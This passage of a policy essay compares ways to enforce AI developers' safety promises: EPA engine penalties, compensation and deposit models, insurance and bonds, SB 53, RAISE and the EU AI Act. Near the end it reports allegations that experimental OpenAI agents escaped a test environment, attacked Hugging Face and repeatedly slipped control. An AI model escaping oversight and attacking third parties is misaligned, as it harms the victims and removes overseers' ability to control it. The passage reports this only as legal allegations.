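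Events gave some support to that second doubt. The final rule, which the EPA issued in September after taking comments, nearly doubled the charge to $3,775 an engine, mainly because of new forecasts of fuel and exhaust-fluid prices. If the later figure was right, the interim rule had undercharged Navistar by $1,856 an engine. The estimate was also partly guesswork, because competitors had never designed their American engines to emit 0.50 grams and the EPA had to estimate what a hypothetical one would have cost. However, the EPA noted that no commenter had shown that Navistar had gained market share or profits.

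The EPA rejected the court's other doubt, reasoning that its standard set the result and left the method to manufacturers, and that refusing relief to a firm that had bet on a different technology would discourage others from experimenting. The agency did accept that paying the charge shouldn't be an ordinary business option. Caterpillar had argued in an earlier case that manufacturers should be free to weigh the charge against the cost of complying. A court rejected this in 2002 because firms could then base their effort to comply on the size of the charge.

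In December 2013 the same appeals court also struck down the final rule, because the EPA had changed the definition of "substantial work" without warning (Judge Rogers, 2013, *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*). The ruling hardly mattered by then, because Navistar had announced in July 2012 that it would adopt the catalytic technology, and the EPA's lawyer told the judges that the company's engines would comply by the beginning of 2014. *Mack Trucks* therefore ended only the interim charge, and neither decision settled whether a firm that backed the wrong technology counts as unable to comply.

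Both sides had a point, because whether Navistar could comply depends on the date considered. In January 2012 it could not, since it needed many months to redesign its trucks. In 2010, when its rivals' engines were already meeting the standard, it could have started that redesign and chose not to. A rule that excuses inability has to specify when the firm must have been unable to comply, because if only the deadline counts, a firm can qualify for the excuse by waiting.

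On 9 July 2026 the EPA again proposed offering the charge, this time to makers of certain diesel engines that need more time to meet the stricter standards for model year 2027 (EPA's fact sheet, *Proposed Rule*, 2026). The proposal would also shorten warranties and delay a requirement that engines stay clean for longer. Later that month the engine maker Cummins decided to introduce its 2027 engines gradually and keep selling current ones, citing the proposed changes as a whole (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Cummins Adjusts 2027 Engine Rollout After EPA Proposal*, 2026). Environmental groups object that the delay penalises the manufacturers that were ahead (Environmental Defense Fund et al., *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027*, 2026). The industry was still waiting for a final rule in mid-November (Clark, *What fleets need to know about EPA’s proposed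 2027 NOx rule changes*, 2026). A charge can make future sales fair, but it can't compensate a firm for hurrying to meet a deadline that the regulator then relaxes, and firms that expect late relief have less reason to prepare.

### Who could verify impossibility in AI

The EPA can test an engine and measure its emissions. It can also look at rivals' engines, which in 2012 were the best evidence that the standard was achievable.

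An AI regulator would often struggle to tell whether a developer could have met the standard it promised. No test measures whether a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights, and RAND's experts disagreed about how well even its third level of security would hold. If one developer met the standard, that would be good evidence against another's claim that it was impossible, though the first might have had help from its government. If no developer met it, the standard might be impossible to meet, or no developer might have paid for the security it required.

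Competitors may not help much either. AI developers that have all missed the same security standard would share an interest in agreeing that it was impossible. Navistar's rivals, by contrast, had complied, so they had good reason to attack its excuse and the knowledge to do it well.

An independent panel of security engineers is the most plausible examiner of a developer's claim that a standard was out of reach. The panel would have access to the developer's designs and budgets, and some help from government agencies that know what state hackers can do. It could judge what the developer tried more reliably than what anyone could have achieved, so it should ask for a record of serious attempts as well as an argument that the standard could not be met.

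The regulator could also require a developer to list, when it publishes its promise, the safeguards it thinks may prove impossible. The developer could later claim the excuse only for those. It would have a reason to keep the list short, because a long one would make the promise less impressive. It would also have to report any trouble meeting the promise as soon as it knew, rather than at the deadline. Early reporting would have exposed Navistar's problem well before its credits ran low.

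### When to charge and when to withhold

A charge makes sense when a shortfall is measurable and does limited harm. The EPA expected its 2012 rule to have a small environmental impact because few engines would use it, they would use it only briefly, and none could emit more than 0.50 grams. Some AI promises are similar. If a developer promises that its tool will detect 95% of its own AI-generated images but the tool detects only 90%, the developer could pay for the gap until the tool reaches 95%. The charge would have to rise monthly instead of yearly because a developer may replace a model within months.

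For catastrophic risks, a charge based on the firm's savings would be far too small. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by releasing a model without a safeguard, and this adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. A charge of $50 million would be fair to competitors, but the expected harm is $1 billion, twenty times as much. To charge the full $1 billion, the regulator would need to know the probability, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. If the disaster happened, the $1 billion would cover a thousandth of the damage.

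A developer that can't build a promised safeguard should withhold the model, which it is almost always able to do. Inability can therefore excuse a developer for lacking the safeguard, but not for releasing the model without it. The Seoul signatories promised to withhold any model they can't make safe enough. Engine law similarly bars manufacturers from selling engines without a certificate, and a manufacturer whose engines exceed the upper limit can't pay a penalty instead of complying. An AI regulator could copy that limit by requiring a minimum set of safeguards that no payment can replace, and allowing charges only for shortfalls above that minimum.

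Few firms would volunteer for such a rule. Suppose withholding its model costs the firm in the example 300, and the penalty for releasing it without the safeguard is higher. The firm would then comply whenever it could, at an average cost of 50, and withhold the model in the remaining 20% of cases. The promise would cost 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100 on average, more than three times what the firm gains by publishing it. A promise to withhold is therefore believable only if the firm gains a great deal from making it, expects almost never to have to act on it, or is required by law to make it. A law would also bind rivals, who could otherwise release a similar model and leave the public no safer.

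Withholding a finished model from sale doesn't remove every risk. A spy can still steal its weights, and the developer may already be using it internally. If the missing safeguard is protection against theft, the developer has to decide before training the model whether to go ahead.

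## Compensation and deposits: who is paid when a promise is broken

Navistar paid charges to the US government for selling engines that missed the emissions standard. None of the money went to competitors that had paid to comply, or to the people who breathed the extra exhaust. A payment costs the firm the same amount whoever receives it, so the choice of recipient affects compliance only by changing the chance that the firm has to pay. That chance usually rises when the money goes to someone with a reason to look for breaches.

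Customers who relied on a promise will look harder for breaches if they can claim compensation. They will also value the promise more, because they get something even if the firm breaks it, and so the firm has more reason to make it. Rivals that kept the same promise are even better than customers at spotting breaches. Paying these rivals would make joining the commitment more attractive to firms that expect to comply, but it would also reward false accusations and encourage a leading firm to propose standards that its rivals will fail to meet.

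People harmed by a breach can usually claim compensation only after the harm occurs, and they must show that the breach caused it. Such claims give a developer good reason to keep a promise that prevents accidents, but hardly any reason to publish a report on time. A written promise may also help claimants prove what the developer should have done, so a cautious developer may avoid promising anything specific.

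Compensation makes firms less willing to admit a breach, because an admission invites claims from everyone who relied on the promise. A regulator can reduce the fine for a firm that comes forward. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes rules that can reduce or waive penalties for firms that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Waiving compensation is harder to justify because it takes money from the victims. The law could instead require compensation in every case and fine firms that hide a breach, with the fine set high enough that admitting the breach would cost less.

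### A model of agreements with compensation

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies agreements in which a party that cheats compensates its partner. Two players meet once. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Before playing, one player can propose an agreement to cooperate, at a cost of ε for arranging it. If the other player accepts and then defects, it owes the proposer δ in compensation. The table uses plain names for the five strategies.

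| Strategy | If the partner proposes an agreement | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Accepts and cooperates | Does not arise, because it always proposes |
| Unconditional cooperator | Accepts and cooperates | Cooperates |
| Open defector | Refuses | Defects |
| False accepter | Accepts and defects | Defects |
| Free-rider | Accepts and cooperates | Defects |

If the partner refuses, the proposer declines to play and both get nothing. When two proposers meet, only one pays for the agreement, so each pays ε/2 on average.

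As in the race model, imitation favours whichever of two strategies earns more against an even mix of both. A proposer earns b − c − ε/2 with another proposer and b − c − ε with a free-rider. A free-rider earns b − c with a proposer and nothing with another free-rider. Proposers therefore win if

ε < 2(b − c)/3.

Against a false accepter, a proposer pays for the agreement, cooperates, gets nothing in return and collects the compensation, which comes to δ − c − ε. The false accepter earns b − δ. Proposers win this contest if

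δ > c + 3ε/4.

If b is 2 and c is 1, arranging the agreement must cost less than 0.67. If it costs 0.4, compensation must exceed 1.3.

Once compensation passed the threshold, raising it further made almost no difference, so the cost of arranging the agreement mattered more. Han and colleagues compared this with a model in which players punish defectors without a prior agreement. When the cost of arranging an agreement was low, punishment had to be about 14 to achieve the same level of cooperation. When that cost was high, punishment did better because it also hurts free-riders, who under an agreement benefit from cooperation that someone else has paid to arrange.

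If the money goes to the state instead of the partner, the proposer earns only −c − ε from a false accepter, and the payment must exceed 2c + 3ε/2, or 2.6 in the example. A fine has to be twice as large as compensation because compensation takes money from the cheat and gives it to the honest player. This difference matters when firms copy whoever does best, but a firm that calculates its own profit would keep the agreement in either case once the payment exceeded 1, the cost of cooperating.

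Proposers do even better if they insist on splitting the cost of the agreement equally. A free-rider then has to pay half or go without a partner. This raises the highest workable cost to 2(b − c), which is 2 in the example. At a cost of 0.4, it lowers the compensation needed to 1.1. If proposers collect only half of what cheats owe them, the compensation has to double.

Much of this success depends on the proposer being free to abandon the deal. A business can refuse to buy from a developer that won't sign, but the public would still face the risk from that developer's models.

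The model also covers only deliberate cheating. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) adds repeated interactions and mistakes. After a failure, players tended to take revenge by defecting in later rounds, but an agreement could survive frequent mistakes if apologies were costly enough to be sincere. For a firm that tried to keep its promise and failed, a payment to its partner could serve as such an apology.

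### When paying is better than keeping the promise

When a promise is broken, contract law usually aims to give the other party what the promise was worth to them. Shavell (1980), in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, showed that damages can substitute for terms that the parties never wrote. A complete contract would list the circumstances that excuse the firm, such as a safeguard that turns out to cost more than it is worth. Writing such a list is expensive, and a court may be unable to check the firm's costs. If the firm instead owes the value of the promise whenever it breaks it, it will keep the promise only when that costs less than paying damages, and the court doesn't need to know the firm's costs.

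Suppose a developer promises its business customers a safeguard worth 80 to them. As in the small model, the developer learns the cost only after promising, and any cost from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Customers know the odds and pay the developer the full value of what they expect to receive, including any compensation.

| Payment for a breach | Chance that the developer keeps the promise | Developer's average gain if the state gets the payment | Developer's average gain if customers get it |
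|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | −2 | 14 |
| 50 | 50% | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| 80 | 80% | 16 | 32 |
| 100 | 100% | 30 | 30 |

With compensation of 80, customers end up with 80 whether or not the developer keeps its promise, so they pay 80 for the promise. The developer's average cost is 48, which leaves a gain of 32, and no other level of compensation produces a larger one. With compensation of 100, the developer always complies, even when it has to spend 95 on a safeguard worth 80.

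Compensation can also make a low-value promise profitable. Suppose a promise would be worth only 30 even if it were certain to be kept. In the small model, when readers are informed, no fine makes this promise profitable for the developer. With compensation of 30, the developer gains 4.5.

Full compensation also makes it easier to handle cases where the developer is unable to keep its promise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody can build the safeguard, which is worth 80 to customers. Customers still get 80 in value, either from the safeguard or as compensation. The developer's average cost rises to 54.4, so it still gains 25.6 on average by promising. No examiner has to decide whether the developer could have complied, because the price of the promise already covers the risk. This works only if customers know the odds and the developer can pay. Fully compensated customers may also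 be less careful, for example by relying on the safeguard for work they should have kept away from the model.

Many people would object that a firm that pays compensation has still broken its promise. An economist would reply that both sides would have agreed to excuse the firm from a ruinously expensive safeguard if they had discussed it beforehand. That reply is persuasive only if the compensation covers the loss.

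American courts would probably refuse to enforce a developer's agreement to pay far more than the loss from a broken promise, even if the aim was to make the promise more believable. A ruling published by Iowa Courts quotes a standard statement of the rule, which lets parties fix damages in advance only at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. In California consumer contracts, according to Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses*, a clause fixing damages is invalid if the sum is meant to substantially exceed the loss and mainly "to serve as a threat to compel compliance".

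Economists disagree about this rule. *A theory of efficient penalty* gives the general argument that courts should enforce whatever rational parties expressly agree to, and the counter-argument that a penalty may deter a breach that would leave the parties better off overall. The rule is a particular problem for promises that are hard to check. If customers detect only a quarter of breaches, the developer would have to owe 320, four times their loss, for each breach they detect to face the right incentive. A regulator can multiply a fine in this way, but a court could well strike out a contract term that did so.

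### Why the public usually has no claim

A contract needs two parties that agree to it, but the readers of a developer's published safety framework haven't agreed to anything or paid for the promise. Courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it, but a person who joined Anthropic because of its old promise to pause would struggle to calculate their loss. A developer could give its customers a claim by copying the framework into their contracts. But if a spy then stole the model weights, the customers might lose nothing, and the people put in danger would have no contract to enforce.

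A legislature can give those people a legal claim that doesn't depend on any promise. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) sets out a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Victims could sue without proving negligence or a defect, and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties. Developers could not use contracts to pass the liability to businesses that build on their models.

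OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would do roughly the opposite. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would limit lawsuits over similar catastrophes if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. This protection would give developers a strong reason to publish, but victims of a merely careless developer could go without compensation.

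Even a generous right to sue works badly for the largest harms. Money can't compensate the dead, and no developer could pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion (Friedman 2025, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*). In the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a developer with $100 billion would expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm, so it would skip a safeguard that costs $200 million. In 999 cases out of 1,000, no disaster would happen and nobody would have a loss to claim for. The idea that a firm should break its promise when damages cost less than compliance would therefore lead firms to take too much risk.

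### Deposits that a firm loses if it breaks its promise

A firm pays a deposit in advance and loses it if it breaks its promise, whether or not anyone is harmed. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, proposed a scheme of this kind for problems such as climate change, where no world government can fine a country that cheats.

The proposal is theoretical. Each participant decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If everyone pays, those who then contribute their agreed share get their deposits back, and the others lose theirs. If anyone declines to pay, the institution returns all the deposits and nobody is obliged to contribute.

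For example, suppose five developers are each asked to spend 10 on shared safety research, and every 1 spent is worth 0.4 to each of them. If all contribute, each receives 20 for a cost of 10. A developer that holds back saves 10 but loses only 4 in benefits, so without a deposit nobody contributes. A deposit of more than 6 makes holding back unprofitable. Each developer also has reason to pay the deposit if it expects the others to, because refusing would cancel the agreement and lose it the net gain of 10.

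The earlier working paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), points out two difficulties with deposits. If at least two players refuse to pay the deposit, no single player can save the agreement by deciding to pay, so everyone may stay out. Players also need enough money for the deposit and the contribution together. A developer with 12 to spend could afford the contribution of 10 but not a deposit of 6 as well. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large task into steps and returning the deposit after each one.

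An institution that holds a firm's deposit can keep the money if the firm breaks its promise, so it doesn't have to collect from an unwilling firm. It can also require the firm to prove that it complied. The firm then loses its deposit if it can't, even when nobody could prove the breach needed to impose a fine. That makes deposits attractive for safety promises that outsiders can't easily check, but also harsh on a firm that tried and failed, unless the terms provide for a partial refund.

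Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in the laboratory. Participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then how much to contribute to a common good. When the agreement needed everyone to join, groups achieved nearly all of the possible gain, which required almost everyone to join and comply. When it needed only some participants, deposits were far less effective and sometimes made things worse, probably because each participant could hope that others would join and contribute instead.

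A later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), found that deposits still worked well when participants were unsure how much they would benefit from the common good. Even deposits too small to deter cheating helped, apparently because paying one showed the others that a participant meant to cooperate. In *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, another public goods experiment, participants could stay out of an agreement or break it after joining. Enforcing compliance significantly increased it only when participation was also enforced.

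These results are discouraging for an agreement like the Paris Call. If it required deposits from every leading developer, Google and Meta could block it by staying out. If it went ahead without them, they would benefit from the others' restraint while risking no deposit of their own. Laboratory participants also play for small sums and can see who has contributed, whereas developers may not know whether a rival has kept its promise.

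Unlike a fine, a deposit costs a developer money even if it keeps every promise. A developer that could earn 20% a year on its money loses 20 a year on a deposit of 100 that pays no interest.

### Bonds and insurance

US law imposes a similar requirement on coal companies. Before a company can get a permit for a surface mine, it must post a bond large enough to pay for the government to restore the land if the company doesn't. The company can usually buy the bond from a financial firm that guarantees payment, so it doesn't have to set aside all the cash. The financial firm is risking its own money, so it has reason to check whether the company is likely to restore the land.

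Bonds suit mining because an inspector can see whether the company has restored the land, and the government can use the bond to hire a contractor if it hasn't. Some AI promises are similar. If a developer fails to commission a promised outside audit, a regulator could use the bond to pay for one, provided the developer was required to give the auditors access. But a bond can't remedy a broken promise to keep model weights secure, because no contractor can retrieve stolen weights once someone has copied them.

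*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes "catastrophe bonds" for AI, modelled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put up money to cover the damage if a defined disaster happened. The developer would pay them 10% to 14% a year, and they would get their money back if the disaster did not happen. Five developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion. Regulators could make this cover a condition of a licence.

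The money at risk belongs to investors, whereas a deposit belongs to the developer. The developer's incentive to be careful therefore comes from its annual payment, which would rise if an independent index rated its safety practices poorly. On $100 million of cover, a rise from 10% to 14% would add $4 million a year. The developer in the earlier example gained $21 million by skipping a six-week test, so a poor rating would need to raise the payment much more to offset that gain. The cover is also small compared with the damage from a real catastrophe. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion, 250 times the upper estimate of the initial cover.

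Insurers can influence a firm more directly by inspecting it, setting conditions for cover and charging more for bad practices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites fire insurers, who founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments almost always adopt the model safety codes that the association and a similar body write. But insurance also weakens a firm's incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, and that it has the most potential to do so for catastrophes that market pressure does little to prevent.

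Trout proposes requiring leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. A single insurer couldn't lose customers to a competitor with laxer conditions. The mandate would also prohibit a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. The proposal's weak point is that a mutual belongs to the companies it has to discipline, and they may all prefer low premiums and easy inspections.

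Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them was. Rivals would then have a reason to prevent breaches, not just to catch them as they would if they received compensation. They could press a careless developer to improve, or share safety tools they would otherwise keep to themselves. The careless developer would still have to pay until it had nothing left, which would limit its temptation to rely on the others. Even so, several developers together could not cover $16 trillion.

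All of these proposals would compensate victims for harm, whether or not the developer had promised anything. An insurer could link compensation to promises by making cover depend on the developer following its own safety framework. If the insurer refused to pay after a breach, that would punish the developer, but it could also leave victims with a claim against a bankrupt company. A better rule would require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover what it can from the developer.

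## Voluntary commitments compared with legal obligations

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that ignores its own safety framework. Since 1 January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to follow their frameworks. The company still writes the rules, but the state can punish it for not following them. The table compares this arrangement with a promise that is not legally binding and with a standard set by the state.

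| | Pure promise | Company's own rules, made binding by law | Standard set by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A framework published under California's SB 53 | Emissions limits for truck engines |
| Who sets the standard | The company | The company, on topics listed in the law | A legislature or agency |
| Who can change it | The company, at any time | The company, if it then publishes its reasons | The legislature or agency, often after public comment |
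| What excuses failure | Whatever the company's wording allows | The same, and good faith also excuses a false statement | Only what the law allows, such as paying a charge |
| Who detects a breach | Journalists, researchers and staff | The same people, and a state that can demand documents | Inspectors and official tests |
| What a breach costs | Reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit for deception | The same, plus up to $1 million per violation in California | Fines, and often a ban on selling the product |

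In the small model, a firm could choose whether to make a promise, and a legal obligation removed that choice. SB 53 removes only part of it, because a large developer must publish a framework but can decide how much to promise in it.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious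 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The legislature started from companies' existing promises. It found that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer must describe its approach to security, but describing fairly ordinary security would seem to satisfy the wording just as well as describing a plan to stop foreign spies.

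When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

The company can change its framework at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it allows no such delay.

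SB 53 also prohibits all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so good faith alone is not enough.

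The exception covers only statements, so a developer that tries to keep a commitment and fails can still be in violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework in March that its security will be able to stop foreign intelligence services by October. Its engineers have a sensible plan, but it doesn't work. The promise was honest and reasonable, so it wasn't a prohibited statement, but failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation. If the engineers had warned in March that the goal was impossible, the developer could face penalties for both the statement and the failure.

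SB 53 therefore does not explicitly excuse a developer that is unable to keep its promise, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. But the developer can avoid a violation by changing the promise in time. If it realises in September that it will miss the date, it can replace "will" with "aims to" and publish its reasons. It has then probably broken no rule, and nobody has had to check whether it could have met the standard.

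The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A head start of a few days may be worth more than that to a leading company. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law doesn't let the state block a release, even if the developer promised in its framework to withhold the model.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

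New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that, as drafted, it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a single violation and $3 million for repeat offences.

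The amended act also lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Hochul has said that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would move New York from enforcing companies' own rules towards setting a standard. The office opened registration for developers in November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

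Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch reports will take effect in 2027. As of December 2026, California's is therefore the only one of the three laws that already binds developers.

The European Union sets more of the standard itself. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever they have promised. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure.

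Words such as "adequately" are imprecise, so a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code writes its own framework, which must cover the risks named in the code, and must give it to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act still binds Meta, for example, which declined to sign. In the race model, by contrast, a developer that stayed out of the pledge faced no penalty.

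The maximum fine in the EU is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

The American state laws may not last. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress in November with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. Companies have also begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker law, developers could again be bound mostly by voluntary commitments, much as carmakers still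 have fuel economy standards but no longer face fines for missing them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised. The case is an early test of how SB 53 works when a company seems not to have kept its own commitments.

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Under it, the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It will place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier determines the safeguards. Forlini reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project says the company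 has broken the law at least three times this year.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through its safety frameworks and system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. It had evaluated these models under its older Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest rating in that framework.

If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but kept them private, it seems to have left out results that SB 53 requires it to summarise when it releases a model. Its best defence may be that the system cards contained the same information under different names. That defence could work for cyberattacks, which both frameworks cover, but it is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess.

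The law doesn't specify how to count violations in a case like this. Counting one violation per release would make OpenAI's maximum penalty $3 million, and counting one per missing tier would raise it to $12 million. In February, a watchdog had also accused the company of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed that claim too (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

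California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, but his case centres on a different failure. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Bonta's office opened an investigation anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

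The California Attorney General filed the suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The missing tiers could still matter, because a breach of another statute can itself count as unfair competition in California. The older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine for failing to follow a framework.

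Bonta had tried negotiation in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure, and secured concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). About a year later he accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce because it is vague.

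### Why a company keeps two documents

OpenAI told Forlini that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. Anthropic did something similar in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

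Companies have legitimate reasons for doing this. A legal document has to follow the law's definitions and list of topics. OpenAI has signed the EU's code, for instance, and the four risks in its document are the same four that the code requires signatories to assess. A voluntary policy can contain recommendations for the whole industry and goals that the company might miss. Anthropic might not have published its jailbreak goal if missing it could have led to a fine.

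The division also reduces the company's legal risk, which is presumably part of its appeal. If only the compliance document is binding, the company can put its impressive promises in the other document. Readers may not notice the difference. Someone who saw that Astra had a "critical" rating might assume that the law required OpenAI to apply the corresponding safeguards.

SB 53 may limit this tactic, though no court has decided the point. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A voluntary policy can fit that description whatever the company calls it, so the attorney general could argue that the duty to comply covers both the voluntary policy and the compliance document. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern, so a company that falsely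 said it was following its voluntary policy could violate the law even if it had no legal duty to follow that policy.

A company could remove most of the confusion about which of its promises are legally binding by marking the ones it accepts as such, but it would have to be willing to show readers how few there are.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Laws against deceiving consumers can cover a promise that appears in no legal document. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) states that, under Florida's test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment. The Federal Trade Commission applies a similar test, and Duball mentions reports in September that the commission was likely to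 escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

The test works best on claims about the present. If a company states that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, the claim becomes false as soon as it releases one untested. California's case against OpenAI largely concerns claims of this kind. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, and later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. KQED reports that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

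These remain allegations. According to Barmann, OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it takes the problem seriously. OpenAI's response may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it doesn't address the charge that the company misdescribed its own precautions.

A promise about the future is harder to challenge in court. "Our security will stop foreign spies by 2028" is neither true nor false in 2026, but it can still mislead people about the present, because it implies that the company intends to keep the promise and has some basis for thinking it can. To prove fraud in an American court, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, not just that it broke it. Consumer protection law can be less demanding, but a company that tried and failed has a good defence against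 either kind of claim.

Florida's complaint alleges that Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on how to control future AI systems, but that the team got only 1% to 2%, mostly on the company's oldest and worst chips. This was not clearly a breach, because when OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it promised 20% only of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, before any deadline had passed. A court could still infer from such a small share that OpenAI never intended to provide the rest, although the company may instead have changed its plans.

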